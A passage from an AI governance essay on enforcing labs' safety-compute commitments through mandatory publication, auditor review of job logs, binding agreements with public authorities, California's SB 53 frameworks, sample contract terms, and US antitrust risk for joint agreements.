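The AI Futures Project's rule that companies must publish their safety work would avoid much of the argument over what counts as safety work, because a lab gains little from capability research that its competitors can read. An auditor would mostly have to check that the lab had published the results, which is far easier than deciding what an experiment was for.

By default, the company would publish all results and all code. It could withhold code covered by exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the unredacted records and have instructions to make sure any progress on capabilities was published.

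The AI Futures Project itself raises the main objection: publication may make the safety work less relevant. A lab that must publish its code won't want to use the software and algorithms behind its newest models. Its researchers might then test a monitoring method on a small, old model, publish everything and satisfy the rule, without learning whether the method works on the model that customers use. More exceptions to the publication rule would make the research more useful but would also give the lab more ways to hide capability work. The group is unsure how far the exceptions should go.

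As an alternative, it suggests that auditors could verify that the compute went to safety and estimate how much the company would gain from any capability insights. The required amount would then change with those gains. Labs could use their newest code without publishing it, but the auditors would have to make the difficult judgment that publication was supposed to avoid.

Publication also suits some kinds of work much better than others. Of the 300 units that the three labs need in year 3, only the 100 for experiments would lead to ordinary research papers. A lab can't publish its customers' traffic, and detailed results of a test for dangerous capabilities could help someone misuse the model. A paper also doesn't show how many chip-hours the work used. A drafter could therefore require labs to publish their experiments, with job logs as proof of the chip-hours used, and rely on confidential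 audits for evaluations and monitoring.

### Binding agreements with public authorities

A research group with one sponsor may be afraid to enforce its own contract, but a public authority has less to lose. The nearest example is OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general, one of which obliges the company to give its nonprofit the resources and personnel that the nonprofit reasonably requires for its mission. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and it calls on OpenAI to publish specific numbers that outsiders can follow over time. Both sides can argue over what the nonprofit "reasonably" requires, whereas a specific number of staff or units would have given the attorneys general something to enforce.

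A company can also make its own promises binding by putting them in its published safety framework. Under California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most capable AI models, a developer that breaks its framework can face penalties. Dean and Larsen want companies to include their compute reports in that framework at first, and later in financial disclosures or reports required by regulation, where false figures carry more serious liability. They expect the risk of liability to make chief executives and boards check the numbers more carefully before signing.

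The drawback of making pledges legally binding is that companies may promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's rules. According to Not For Private Gain, it is narrower than the company's older voluntary framework. The older one covers models that OpenAI uses internally and commits the company to working with outside testers, while the new one largely covers models it releases and says that the company "may" seek outside input. These critics see the change as a retreat. It could also be ordinary legal caution, but either way, legal force gives companies a reason to promise less. Even so, a small enforceable pledge may be worth more to researchers than a large one that the company can withdraw.

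An authority that wanted to bind the three labs could start from terms like these:

> The labs will deliver 25 units each quarter, in addition to the yearly average of the safety compute they provided in the three years before signing. For each unit they miss, they will pay the higher of the market prices on the due date and the payment date. Chips that the labs' affiliates or contractors run on their behalf count as the labs' own. An auditor may read all job logs and will publish the number of units delivered and whether the work met the definition in the annex. The labs may ask the auditor to withhold technical details but not these findings. Any reduction takes effect 12 months after the labs announce it.

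A joint agreement also raises an antitrust problem in the US, because the labs are competitors. According to thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could treat a coordinated slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. Labs that pay into a common research fund are probably at less risk than labs that agree to take compute away from customers or from training new models. Labs would need the government's involvement before signing the second kind of agreement.
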